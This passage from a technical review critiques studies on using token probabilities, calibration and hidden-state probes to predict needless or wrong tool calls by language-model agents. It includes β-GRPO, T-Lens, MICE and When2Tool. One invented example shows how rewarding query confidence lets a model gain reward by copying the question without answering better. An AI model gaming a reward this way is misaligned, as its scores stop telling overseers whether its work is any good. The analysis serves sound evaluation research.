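| Instruct, PPO | 0.333 / 0.297 | 0.250 / 0.250 | 0.262 / 0.262 | 0.138 / 0.116 |
| Instruct, GRPO | 0.402 / 0.402 | 0.125 / 0.063 | 0.343 / 0.302 | 0.116 / 0.116 |

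The confident group did better in ten comparisons, tied in six and never did worse. If confidence were irrelevant and the ten comparisons were independent, the confident group would do better in all ten about once in 1,000 tries. They aren't independent, because the four versions answered questions from the same datasets, but the pattern is still hard to explain by chance.

The individual gaps are much less reliable. The largest is on Bamboogle, where the last version scored 0.125 in one group and 0.063 in the other. Bamboogle has 125 questions, and no whole number of correct answers out of 125 gives either score. If the scores are fractions of questions answered correctly, the number of questions must be 16 or a multiple of 16. The gap is therefore at most 14 correct answers against 7 on 112 questions, and could be as small as 2 against 1 on 16.

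The result also reflects the wording of the query, as well as the choice to search. It uses the lowest token probability in the query, which is the MAX score described earlier, and like G-NLL this score mixes the two. If a model copies the user's question into its query, the copied words are all highly predictable, whether or not the model needed the search.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues include an example of such copying but don't comment on it. Their trained model was asked which country the football club Sul America Esporte Clube is in, and it searched for the question almost word for word, with a confidence of 0.99.

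A response with several searches also has more tokens that could be improbable. A model that isn't making progress may search repeatedly, which lowers the score, and then answer wrongly. This would link low scores to wrong answers even if the probability of any single query didn't help predict whether the answer was right. The score also doesn't show when the model needed a search but didn't make it.

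The evidence supports a narrower finding than the paper's claim that higher certainty reflects a better view of the model's "knowledge boundary". Among several attempts at a question, those with more predictable queries tend to end in right answers somewhat more often. This could help in choosing among attempts, regardless of what the model knows about itself.

### Rewarding confident searches

Wu, Zhang and colleagues turned this finding into a training method, β-GRPO. It differs from ordinary GRPO in that an attempt that includes a search earns its reward only if the search was confident enough:

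$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right and } \min_i p_i > \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ are the probabilities of all tokens in the attempt's search calls, including the tags that open and close each call. An attempt without searches needs only a right answer to earn the reward. With the threshold $\beta$ at 0.4, a right answer found through a query whose least likely token had a probability of 0.3 gets the same reward as a wrong answer.

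A model trained with this reward from the start did not learn to search effectively. Wu, Zhang and colleagues therefore took the 3-billion-parameter Search-R1, which could already search, and continued its training with the new reward. They also continued training a second copy with the ordinary reward, which makes the comparison well matched.

| Measure | Ordinary reward | Confidence threshold |
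|---|---|---|
| Exactly right answers, average of seven datasets | 30.9% | 34.4% |
| Searches that memory could have replaced | 21.10% | 19.89% |
| Errors in steps without a search | 42.04% | 34.71% |

The new reward gave better results on all seven datasets. The threshold hardly mattered, with averages of 34.1% at 0.2 and 33.6% at 0.6. During training, the ordinary reward fluctuated without clear improvement, so part of the advantage may come from comparison with a model that had stopped learning.

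After training that rewarded confidence, needless searches fell by only 1.2 percentage points. The drop should have been much larger if a confident query were a sign that the model needed the search. Most of the change was in steps without a search, where errors fell by 7.3 points, and those steps have no query whose confidence could be rewarded directly. The improved accuracy therefore doesn't show that confidence in a query indicated a need to search.

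The paper also counts 115 questions that the β-GRPO model answered correctly with higher confidence and the comparison model answered incorrectly. It presents them as clear benefits of greater confidence, but two models of similar quality will give different answers to some questions. The count means little without the number of questions that only the comparison model answered correctly.

### When confidence is a training target

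*Learning When Not to Act*, from June 2026, uses confidence in training in another way. Besides reducing the reward for needless tool calls, it changes how strongly individual tokens affect learning. In attempts with tool calls, 20% of the tokens in each round of reasoning count one and a half times as much as the others. These are the least confident tokens if the final answer is right and the most confident if it is wrong. Tokens in attempts without tool calls keep their ordinary weights.

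Without this reweighting, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on HotpotQA fell from 54.1 to 51.4, and its accuracy on MATH fell from 90.0% to 86.6%. It also made fewer calls on HotpotQA, 1.48 per question instead of 1.99. The paper interprets this as a policy that is more conservative and less certain about when to use tools. The results fit that interpretation but don't measure certainty. The main experiments track accuracy, calls and the amount of text, and don't test whether confidence predicts right choices.

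The fully trained model's tool calls also give some reason for doubt. On GSM8K, the original Qwen2.5-7B got 90.2% of the problems right without tools. After training meant to teach it when not to use tools, it still made 1.01 calls per problem, compared with 1.08 after ordinary GRPO. The reduction came mainly on questions that require looking up facts, from 2.87 calls to 2.08. On mathematics overall, the new method made slightly more calls than GRPO (0.99 against 0.96).

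The extra weights push this model to be more confident in right attempts than in wrong ones, because they further boost tokens it was unsure of in right attempts and further cut tokens it was confident of in wrong ones. Finding that difference in confidence after training would show that the training had worked, perhaps on new questions too, but it would be poor evidence that the probabilities revealed a sense of its limits that the model already had.

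Training on a confidence score can also make the score uninformative. As an invented example, suppose the lowest token probability is 0.9 in half of a model's queries and 0.3 in the other half, and that these queries lead to right answers 60% and 30% of the time, respectively. Under β-GRPO with a threshold of 0.4, right answers in the second group get no reward. The model can get those rewards by making its queries more predictable, for instance by copying the question, without answering any better. If every query then scores 0.9, 45% of the answers are still right, but the score no longer helps identify them.

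The SMART experiment has a version of this problem because Qian and colleagues trained the model to produce the same marker tokens whose probabilities they later read as confidence. A more demanding test would train the model on markers from Time and Intention alone, as they did, and then measure the confidence gap on Math problems. It would judge each choice by whether that particular model could solve the step unaided, rather than by GPT-4o's marks.

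## How well token probabilities predict wrong tool calls

Fifty steps are too few to measure how well confidence separates right choices from wrong ones. Other studies have scored hundreds or thousands of tool calls without retraining the models for the experiment. These studies mostly cover calls that a model wrote, so their results can show whether token probabilities predict a bad call, but not whether they predict a failure to make a needed one.

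### Eight models on one benchmark

Ye and colleagues took their requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark that gives a model descriptions of functions and checks the calls it writes. Their 1,000 solvable requests fall into four groups, depending on whether the model is given only the function it needs or others as well, and on whether one call is enough. Each of the 240 unanswerable requests comes with a single function that can't fulfill it, so any call is wrong.

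A model's greedy output counted as right if its functions and arguments matched the reference. The researchers left out outputs that software couldn't parse (3.4% on average for the solvable requests), because such calls would never run. The table gives the AUROC of six scores, averaged over the eight models. Semantic entropy uses ten extra samples, grouped by their parsed structure. The self-check score is the probability the model assigned to the option "True" when given its own answer and the ten samples.

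| Requests | G-NLL | AVG | MAX | Semantic entropy | Self-check | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function, one call | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Several functions, one call | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| One function, several calls | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Several functions, several calls | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
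| All solvable requests | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| All, plus unanswerable ones | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

G-NLL, the sum over all tokens, is highest in every row but one, although it needs only a single output. Its lead over semantic entropy is small, and in a model-by-model comparison the difference was significant only when the data included unanswerable requests. On solvable requests, semantic entropy matched G-NLL when the researchers raised the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5. Extra samples probably add little at the lower temperature because they tend to repeat the same call. Ten samples contained an average of 3.4 distinct calls, compared with 6.4 distinct answers to ordinary factual questions.

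An AUROC in this range is useful but leaves many errors in place. Models got 79% of the hardest group right, and withholding the least confident 30% of calls raised accuracy on the rest to 86%. Out of every 100 calls, this withholds about 11 wrong ones and 19 right ones, and lets about 10 wrong ones through.

### Meaningful tokens and mixed tasks

These figures changed little when Ye and colleagues restricted G-NLL to the tokens that carry a decision, using the rules described earlier. On all solvable requests, mean AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but the median change across the eight models was zero. Calibration improved much more, with smooth ECE (a version of expected calibration error that doesn't depend on bins) falling from 0.147 to 0.091.

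For example, suppose every call includes a choice between two equivalent quotation marks, and the model gives the one it picks a probability of 0.8. If the other tokens of one call have a combined probability of 0.95, the whole string gets 0.76. A call whose other tokens have 0.70 gets 0.56. Leaving out the quotation mark raises these values to 0.95 and 0.70. The first call ranks above the second either way, so AUROC stays the same. The higher values help here because the probability of the whole string was mostly lower than the share of calls that were right. The order could change only if the dropped tokens had much lower probabilities in some calls than in others.

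AUROC can be lower for a mixture of request types than for each type alone, which matters to anyone who wants one threshold for all of them. Suppose that short calls score 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong, and long calls score 0.75 when right and 0.65 when wrong. AUROC is 1 for each type. If all four cases are equally common, AUROC for the mixture drops to 0.75, because a quarter of the comparisons between right and wrong calls are between a right long call (0.75) and a wrong short call (0.85), and the wrong call scores higher.

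Combining the groups lowered AUROC only for AVG, and only slightly, from 0.72–0.76 on the separate groups to 0.71 overall. G-NLL's AUROC didn't fall, probably because G-NLL tends to rise with output length, and requests that need several calls have longer outputs and more errors. Length can't explain G-NLL's result once the unanswerable requests are included, since length alone then has an AUROC of 0.49, about chance.

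### Confident calls to unsuitable tools

In one BFCL request, the user asks for the area of a triangle, but the only function available computes body mass index from weight and height. Google's Gemma-3-4B called it anyway and passed the triangle's height as a person's height. In *T-Lens*, Malagnino, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied such mistakes, where the model should have made no call. They examined 12,484 calls by nine models in 14 configurations and classed a call as inappropriate if none of the available tools could serve the request.

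They set a threshold for each score on separate calls that needed a tool, aiming to withhold 5% of them. The rate on new calls differed slightly. The table also shows each score's results when its threshold is adjusted afterwards to withhold exactly 5% of the necessary calls.

| Score | Inappropriate calls withheld | Necessary calls withheld | Inappropriate calls withheld at exactly 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
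| First-token log-probability | 22.4% | 7.3% | 20.0% | 0.634 |
| G-NLL | 22.9% | 5.8% | 20.6% | 0.685 |
| Self-check (extra model call) | 39.1% | 5.6% | 37.2% | 0.820 |
| Output entropy | 41.4% | 7.5% | 34.9% | 0.800 |
| T-Lens | 56.4% | 6.3% | 52.2% | 0.852 |
| Probe trained on labeled calls | 61.3% | 6.7% | 56.0% | – |

If 200 of 1,000 calls are inappropriate, roughly the rate in this test, using the first-token score to withhold calls would stop 45 inappropriate calls and 58 necessary ones. Using T-Lens would stop 113 inappropriate calls and 50 necessary ones.

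Output entropy is the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions, so higher values mean lower confidence. In the triangle case it was higher than for 89% of necessary calls, but still low enough to pass a threshold set near the 95th percentile. This may be partly because the rest of a call is easy to predict once the model has begun it. Only one function is available, and it has an argument called "height". High probabilities on those tokens show that the call is a natural continuation, but the function may still not suit the request.

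The first token's probability should avoid this problem, but it did no better than G-NLL. In eight of the 14 configurations, the model generated reasoning before its answer. That reasoning may already determine the call, in which case the first token of the answer will have a probability near 1 whether or not the call is appropriate. Output entropy included any reasoning tokens, while G-NLL and the first-token score covered only the answer. The gap between 41% and 23% therefore doesn't show that entropy is a better formula than G-NLL.

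T-Lens adds information from the hidden state just before the answer. Malagnino and colleagues used an existing technique that turns a word into a direction in the model's hidden states. They contrasted words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable" with their opposites, then split the resulting direction into a part related to uncertainty, a part related to whether a tool applies, and a remainder that they discarded. If $u$ and $a$ measure how far the hidden state lies along the first two parts, and $e$ is the output entropy, the score is

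$$s = z(u) + z(a) + z(e)$$

where $z$ puts each number on a common scale, using its mean and standard deviation on necessary calls. The method needs no examples of inappropriate calls. For the triangle, $a$ was at the 95th percentile, which was just enough to push $s$ over its threshold.

It is less clear whether $a$ measures a tool's suitability in particular. The method still withheld 53.8% of inappropriate calls on average when it started from word pairs unrelated to tools, such as "happy" and "unhappy". Much of the signal seems to be a general contrast between positive and negative words.

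T-Lens also outperformed the token-probability scores on two other benchmarks, with the same directions and exactly 5% of necessary calls withheld. On RelyToolBench, it stopped 55.2% of inappropriate calls, compared with 15.0% for output entropy and 8.7% for G-NLL. That result comes mostly from one Llama model, because the other five rarely called a tool when none fit. On MetaTool, where the model chooses among ten plugins, T-Lens stopped only 16.5%, while the self-check stopped 34.7%.

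### Why G-NLL looks good in one study and poor in the other

Ye and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.78 for G-NLL with unanswerable requests included. This isn't directly comparable to the 23% of inappropriate calls stopped in the study by Malagnino and colleagues, because the two studies use different models and requests and count different errors. Suppose someone asks for a hotel room for two nights and the model calls the right booking function but enters four nights. Ye and colleagues count this call as wrong, so a low confidence score improves G-NLL's result. Malagnino and colleagues count it as necessary because the request did need a tool, so the same low score worsens G-NLL's result.

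G-NLL withheld 5.8% of all necessary calls but only 3.9% of those with the right function and arguments. If four in five necessary calls were fully correct, it must have withheld about 13% of the others. These figures suggest that the score was picking up wrong functions or arguments, which this test wasn't designed to detect.

AUROC itself also hides how a score performs at the thresholds people use. Let $C(b)$ be the share of bad calls withheld when the threshold also withholds a share $b$ of acceptable ones. Then

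$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 C(b)\,db$$

so AUROC averages over every threshold, including those that would withhold most of the acceptable calls. A limit of 5% uses only the first twentieth of this range.

Two invented scores both have an AUROC of 0.75. The first ranks half of the bad calls above every acceptable call and ranks the other half no better than chance, so $C(b) = 0.5 + 0.5b$. The second spreads the bad calls evenly over the more suspicious half of the range, so $C(b)$ is $2b$ up to $b = 0.5$ and 1 after that. At the threshold that withholds 5% of acceptable calls, the first stops 52.5% of bad calls and the second stops 10%.

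Similarly, on RelyToolBench, output entropy and the entropy of the first answer token had almost the same AUROC (0.689 and 0.688). But at 5%, output entropy stopped 15.0% of inappropriate calls, while the entropy of the first answer token stopped 22.8%.

The best limit on the share of necessary calls withheld depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For T-Lens on BFCL, raising this limit stopped more additional inappropriate calls than necessary ones only up to about 4%. If withholding a necessary call is as harmful as making an inappropriate one, a limit of 4% or 5% is about right. A system that can delete files might reasonably use a much higher limit.

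Keeping the share of necessary calls withheld within a chosen limit is also difficult. Malagnino and colleagues set thresholds on requests written by experts, again aiming for 5%, and applied them to requests from real users. The thresholds then withheld 10.5% of necessary calls with G-NLL, 15.5% with output entropy and 18.8% with T-Lens.

### Confidence scored by its usefulness

Costs are built into the evaluation in *MICE for CATs* (2025), a paper on estimating confidence in tool calls. Carrying out a right call earns 1 point, doing nothing earns 0, and carrying out a wrong call costs $k$ points. If a call is right with probability $p$, carrying it out is worth $p - k(1-p)$ on average, so the system should do it only when

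$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for $k = 1$ and 0.9 for $k = 9$. These thresholds are correct only if the confidence score is calibrated, so poor calibration loses points even when the ranking is good.

MICE (model-internal confidence estimation) applies a language model's final output step to the hidden states of each earlier layer, which gives the text the model would have produced from that layer. It then measures how similar each layer's text is to the finished call. A small classifier combines these similarities with the raw confidence, which is the product of the call's token probabilities, excluding formatting tokens. In the paper, each of three Llama models had its own classifier, trained on 1,500 calls to 50 tools and tested on 750 other calls.

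The table compares raw confidence, raw confidence corrected with a histogram of past accuracy, and the better of two MICE classifiers. The last two columns give the average points per request.

| Model | Score | Smooth ECE | Wrong call costs 1 | Wrong call costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | raw | 0.184 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| | corrected | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| | MICE | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
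| Llama-3.1-8B | raw | 0.229 | −0.129 | −0.579 |
| | corrected | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| | MICE | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | raw | 0.312 | −0.209 | −1.528 |
| | corrected | 0.036 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | MICE | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.013 |

With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong call, a system using Llama-3.2-3B's raw confidence loses 1.528 points per request. To lose that much, it must have carried out wrong calls on at least 17% of requests, each with a confidence above 0.9. The correction raises the score to 0.000, which a system would also get by never making a call.

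MICE did slightly better. Judging by the results for a very small penalty, about 42% of Llama-3-8B's calls were right, so a perfect filter would have scored about 0.42 points per request. MICE scored 0.024. On tools absent from its training data, it did no better than the histogram correction. Raw confidence was about three times as important to the classifier as any other input, so the token probabilities were informative even though they were far too high.

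On BFCL, by contrast, where models were right much more often than in the MICE test, Ye and colleagues found that the probability of the whole string was too low. The MICE test also counted a call as right only if it matched the reference exactly, which probably lowered accuracy further. A correction fitted on one set of tools can therefore make calibration worse on another. For example, a probability of 0.8 should be raised if those calls are right 90% of the time, but lowered if they are right 40% of the time.

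### Trained probes against token probabilities

If hidden states contain information about errors that token probabilities lack, a probe trained to detect wrong calls should do better than a token-based score. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, using BFCL and 18 open models but dropping the least accurate from the comparison. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of each call and compared them with perplexity, which ranks calls in the same order as AVG.

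Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80, and those for models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher than those for models with around 8 billion. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.80 for the larger models and 0.62 for the smaller ones, where it varied widely (standard deviation 0.22). Some of this variation is likely to be noise, because each test set had only 225 calls, of which typically around 30 were wrong.

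The probes also detected kinds of error that were absent from their training data. In one experiment, they were trained on wrong values, missing arguments and syntax errors, then tested on needless calls, invented names and arguments of the wrong type. AUROC stayed above 0.75 for many models.

Testing the probes on a different collection of requests lowered their scores more. When Yeats and colleagues trained and tested probes for wrong argument values on Glaive, a set of about 35,000 calls, AUROC was at least 0.92. When they trained on Glaive and tested on BFCL, or the reverse, AUROC peaked at about 0.70 to 0.75.

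A probe with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 90% of errors, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls by the larger models and 50% to 60% of those by the smaller ones. Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models, made 888 correct calls and 112 errors per 1,000. At these rates, a monitor would catch about 100 of the errors and interrupt at least 440 correct calls.

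Probes did not outperform token probabilities in longer tasks. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on multi-step office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. On tasks with no attempt to mislead the model, the mean log-probability of the call's tokens had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.80, and the probes had one between 0.62 and 0.70. These differences weren't statistically significant after correction for the study's many comparisons, so they don't show that token probabilities are better.

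The two studies probed the hidden state at different positions. Yeats and colleagues read it after the model had written the call, when it can reflect the function and arguments the model chose. Bhandari and Lingthep read it before the first token of the call, which makes errors harder to detect, whereas the token score used the whole call. They also had only about 340 training examples per model.

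Hidden states can also help predict wrong tool calls without a trained probe. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states from a few example requests for each tool. A call was more likely to name the wrong tool if the request's hidden state was about equally close to the averages for two tools. On BFCL, this signal had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 for three models. But a separate text-encoding model given only the request identified the right tool about as well as the hidden states did. The signal may therefore partly reflect requests whose wording fits two tools, rather than anything particular to the model's choice.

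## When the hidden state signals a need and the chosen action ignores it

Probes can also be used before the model chooses between answering and looking up, to test whether its hidden state contains information about the need for a tool. Several studies found that it often does, but that the action probability frequently doesn't match that information. Some of the researchers conclude that models know when they need a tool but fail to act on that knowledge. There is good evidence for the mismatch, but weaker evidence that the models "know" they need a tool.

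### A need probe and an action probe

Cheng and colleagues trained two linear probes on the hidden states of each model in their calculator and search experiment. The *need probe* predicts whether a question is tool-necessary for that model, meaning the model got at least one of ten unaided runs wrong. The *action probe* predicts whether the model will call the tool. They fitted both probes at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question, then tested them on the held-out 30% of questions.

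They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables. If the probe predicts "yes" for a share $p$ of the questions, "yes" is true for a share $q$, and both hold for a share $b$, then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{b - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that is unrelated to the truth scores 0.

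On arithmetic, the need probe, a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, had an MCC above 0.4 across much of the middle and late layers for most models. If each call counts as a "yes", the four models' own choices have MCCs between −0.07 and 0.22, so the probe generally predicted need better than those choices did. On TruthfulQA, far fewer positions passed 0.4, mostly in the Llama models and near the end of the question.

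The action probe passed 0.4 at most positions on both tasks. This is almost guaranteed in the last layer, because the model computes the probability of the call token from that layer's hidden state. The upcoming choice was also readable in earlier layers and at earlier tokens, which is more informative.

Asking the models directly worked worse than probing them. When Cheng and colleagues first asked the models whether a tool was necessary, their "yes" and "no" answers had MCCs between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every question in TruthfulQA. Asking this question also changed whether the models called the tool on 18% to 49% of questions.

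### Nearly perpendicular directions

Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. With $w_n$ for the need probe and $w_a$ for the action probe, the cosine of the angle between them is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_n^{\top} w_a}{\lVert w_n\rVert\,\lVert w_a\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In the two Qwen models, the directions were partly aligned at some intermediate positions on arithmetic. At the last token and in the late layers, where the hidden state determines the first token of the reply, the cosine fell close to 0. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-70B, where the cosine at the last token and last layer was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

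Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of $w_n$ to the hidden state changes the action probe's score (before the sigmoid) by $\alpha\,w_a^{\top}w_n$, which is close to zero if the two directions are nearly perpendicular. Strengthening the need signal at that point would then barely change the action probe's prediction. Cheng and colleagues think this is why the models' choices don't follow need.

The angle between the probes is weaker evidence than it may seem, because perpendicular probes can still give the same readings. Suppose two entries of the hidden state always rise and fall together. A probe that reads only the first is perpendicular to one that reads only the second, yet they agree on every question. How closely two probes' readings match across questions also depends on how the entries of the hidden state vary together, which the cosine doesn't measure.

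Two unrelated labels would also usually give a cosine near 0. In a space with 8,192 dimensions, like that of the 70B model, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value. Need and action were already only weakly correlated in the models' behavior, so the angle is partly another measure of the mismatch it is meant to explain.

The evidence that the action direction affects the model's choice is stronger. The researchers took questions on which Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B had made the wrong choice and pushed the hidden states along $w_a$ towards the right one. This corrected at least 94.5% of the choices in seven of eight tests. The exception was Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, where it produced a search on only 66.2% of the questions where the model should have searched but hadn't. The researchers did not run the same test on the need direction, and they describe their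 result for that direction as correlational.

### Mismatches where the need probe is nearly certain

To locate the errors, Cheng and colleagues compared, for each question, whether the model needed the tool, what the need probe indicated at the last token and layer, and what the model did. In most mismatches, the probe was right but the model took the wrong action, which they call the "knowing-doing gap".

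Weak need signals don't explain many of the mismatches between signal and action. The paper plots each question's $P(\text{call})$, the probability of a call relative to its best alternative, against the need probe's output. If weak signals caused the mismatches, they would cluster where the probe's output is near 0.5, but many had outputs close to 0 or 1. A model could thus answer directly even when the probe indicated with near certainty that it needed the tool.

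The plot probably exaggerates this certainty. It covers all the questions, including those used to train the probe, and a classifier with thousands of weights can become nearly certain about its own training examples. The problem is worse for TruthfulQA because it has only 817 questions.

In a further test, run only on held-out questions, software forced a tool call whenever the probe indicated a need and blocked it otherwise. The table shows the share of mismatched choices before and after this intervention. The last column gives the rate on the full dataset for a model that never calls the tool.

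| Model and task | Model's own choice | Probe's choice | Never calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The drop from 41.6% to 9.4% is the largest, but removing the calculator would have achieved about 27 of those 32 points, because Qwen3-8B rarely needed it. The arithmetic result for Llama-3.1-8B is more impressive because that model needed the calculator on about 41% of the problems, so neither always using it nor never using it would have come close to 14.8%. The probe also beat both alternatives on TruthfulQA, though by less.

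Since the software always followed the probe's output, the middle column is the probe's error rate. The test doesn't show whether the final answers improved, which also depends on how well the models use the tools.

### Comparing the signals on When2Tool

Sun and colleagues did measure final answers. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 environments, each a type of task with its own tools. Six test whether the model can do a computation, six whether it has the necessary knowledge, and six whether it can follow a procedure without making mistakes. In each group, one environment requires three dependent steps.

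Every environment has three levels of difficulty. In one, the easy task is to calculate the number of ways to choose 4 things from 6, and the hard task is to do the same for 40 from 80. In another, the tasks range from decoding "SOS" in Morse code to decoding an invented cipher. Without tools, the six models solved an average of 69.4% of easy tasks, 54.4% of medium ones and 15.5% of hard ones.

A probe trained on the hidden states of all layers predicted whether the model would fail a task without tools. On the 15 single-step environments, its AUROC ranged from 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B. With 90 training examples instead of 900, the AUROC was still between 0.81 and 0.89.

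The experiment compared the probe with other signals by using each one to control Qwen3-4B in the same way. If a signal favored a direct answer, software started the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it started the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then continued the reply and could still do the opposite. Each cell gives accuracy, then the average number of tool calls per task, at five increasingly strict settings.

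| Signal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 91.1% / 0.99 | 90.4% / 0.76 | 88.5% / 0.58 | 84.8% / 0.46 | 74.7% / 0.29 |
| "Yes"/"No" question | 88.6% / 0.95 | 87.1% / 0.76 | 85.5% / 0.62 | 81.4% / 0.50 | 77.5% / 0.36 |
| First-token likelihood | 86.7% / 0.94 | 85.6% / 0.76 | 82.9% / 0.60 | 78.4% / 0.45 | 75.2% / 0.32 |
| Verbal confidence | 89.5% / 1.03 | 89.5% / 1.03 | 89.5% / 1.03 | 82.4% / 0.52 | 78.2% / 0.36 |

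The signals lead to different numbers of calls at the same setting, so it is fairer to compare cells with similar call counts. At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe scored 3.3 points higher than the "Yes"/"No" question and 4.8 points higher than first-token likelihood. Verbal confidence had the same results at the first three settings because the model gave many tasks the same confidence score.

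The probe's lead nearly disappears at the smallest budgets. The probe had the lowest accuracy at the last setting, but it also made the fewest calls. Linear interpolation between its last two settings gives an estimated accuracy of about 79% at 0.36 calls, roughly a point above the "Yes"/"No" question and verbal confidence. With so few calls, many tasks that need a tool have to go without one, however well the tasks are ranked.

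The action probability did particularly badly. On its own, the model made 0.94 calls per task and got 89.2% right. When first-token likelihood determined whether to make a call, the model made the same number of calls but got only 86.7% right. The added sentence may have caused some of the drop, but the probe used the same sentences and did better.

The comparison favors the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on 900 labeled tasks from the same environments as the test, while the other signals needed no training. Its advantage could come from richer information in the hidden state, from training on similar tasks, or from both.

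### Ability or apparent difficulty

The main objection to the claim in the title of Sun and colleagues' paper, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, is that a probe can pick up how hard a question looks, as noted earlier. Even a program that counts digits could predict fairly well which multiplications a model will get wrong, although it contains no information about the model.

Sun and colleagues tested part of this objection by training a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, without data on which tasks the model had failed. At one setting, it reached 82.2% accuracy with 0.47 calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.46 for the original probe. Training on the model's own failures apparently helped. But the original probe also had more training examples, including medium tasks, and the researchers say the result doesn't rule out surface cues.

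The probe trained on difficulty alone also outperformed two of the confidence signals at similar budgets. The "Yes"/"No" question gave 81.4% with 0.50 calls, and first-token likelihood gave 78.4% with 0.45. At that budget, a system could beat the model's own action probability by recognizing hard-looking tasks, without any self-assessment.

The need probe also worked within each level of difficulty. On medium tasks, its AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.91, so it must use more than the level. It could still be recognizing the type of task, which would be enough if the model fails nearly all medium tasks of one type and passes nearly all of another. A useful baseline would predict need from the model's failure rate for each of the 45 combinations of environment and level.

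The weaker results on factual questions fit the objection. A long chain of additions looks harder than a short one, but a question about an obscure person can look like one about a famous person. Cheng and colleagues offer this explanation for their weaker probes on TruthfulQA. Alternatively, the models may have less information about which facts they lack, or 817 questions may be too few to train a good probe.

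The probe from When2Tool was less accurate on six existing sets of factual questions. Without retraining, its AUROC on Qwen3-4B was between 0.67 and 0.80. Probes trained on each new set did only somewhat better on most of them, from 0.64 to 0.84, so the change of task explains only part of the drop. Some signal transfers, so the original probe did not merely memorize the 15 environments. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 still misranks about three in ten pairs of a question that needs a tool and one that doesn't.

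On HotpotQA, the best setting of a retrained probe cut searches from 802 to 404 and raised accuracy from 26.0% to 28.8%, a gain of seven questions out of 250. When the prompt simply stated that tool use was mandatory, the model made only 367 searches and accuracy stayed at 26.0%. Most of the probe's reduction could therefore come from fewer repeated searches on the same question rather than from identifying needless searches.

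### Probes trained on labels from outside the model

Two other studies found similar signals, but their labels don't depend on what the tested model can do. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced MeCo in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*. They showed a model pairs of prompts, one asking it to display good judgment about its own limits and one asking for the opposite, and took the main direction in which the hidden states differed. The model then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether it needed a tool. MeCo read the hidden state at that first word and used one threshold for "Yes" and another for "No" to decide whether to trust the answer.

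MeCo was more accurate than a threshold on the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", but its lead was much smaller in some conditions. With a short prompt on Metatool, a set of 1,040 requests, Llama-3-8B's own answers were right 58.3% of the time. The probability threshold raised this to 62.7%, and MeCo raised it to 74.0%. With a longer prompt that included examples, the figures were 61.9%, 63.5% and 65.0%. After the model was fine-tuned on decisions about tool use, MeCo led the threshold by 1.5 points with the short prompt.

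On a further test about retrieval, MeCo beat the probability threshold by only one point for Llama-3-8B and two for Mistral-7B. The questions that required a search were about recent news, and the others were about common facts such as the Earth's orbit. The correct decision on whether to search was the same for every model, so a high score shows that a model recognizes requests that usually need a lookup, but not that it recognizes gaps in its own knowledge.

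Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, looked for the features such a probe uses. They passed hidden states through a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A probe on these features predicted whether the next step in a reference solution was a tool call, with 75.3% accuracy for GPT-OSS-20B and 71.4% for Gemma-3-27B. About half the steps required a call. Probes on the raw hidden states were more accurate but harder to interpret.

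The strongest features responded to numbers, mathematical expressions, measurements, and legal or formal language. These are properties of the request, which fits the objection about surface cues. Removing ten features changed four of ten probe predictions for GPT-OSS-20B, but the researchers did not test whether the features affect the model's own choice.

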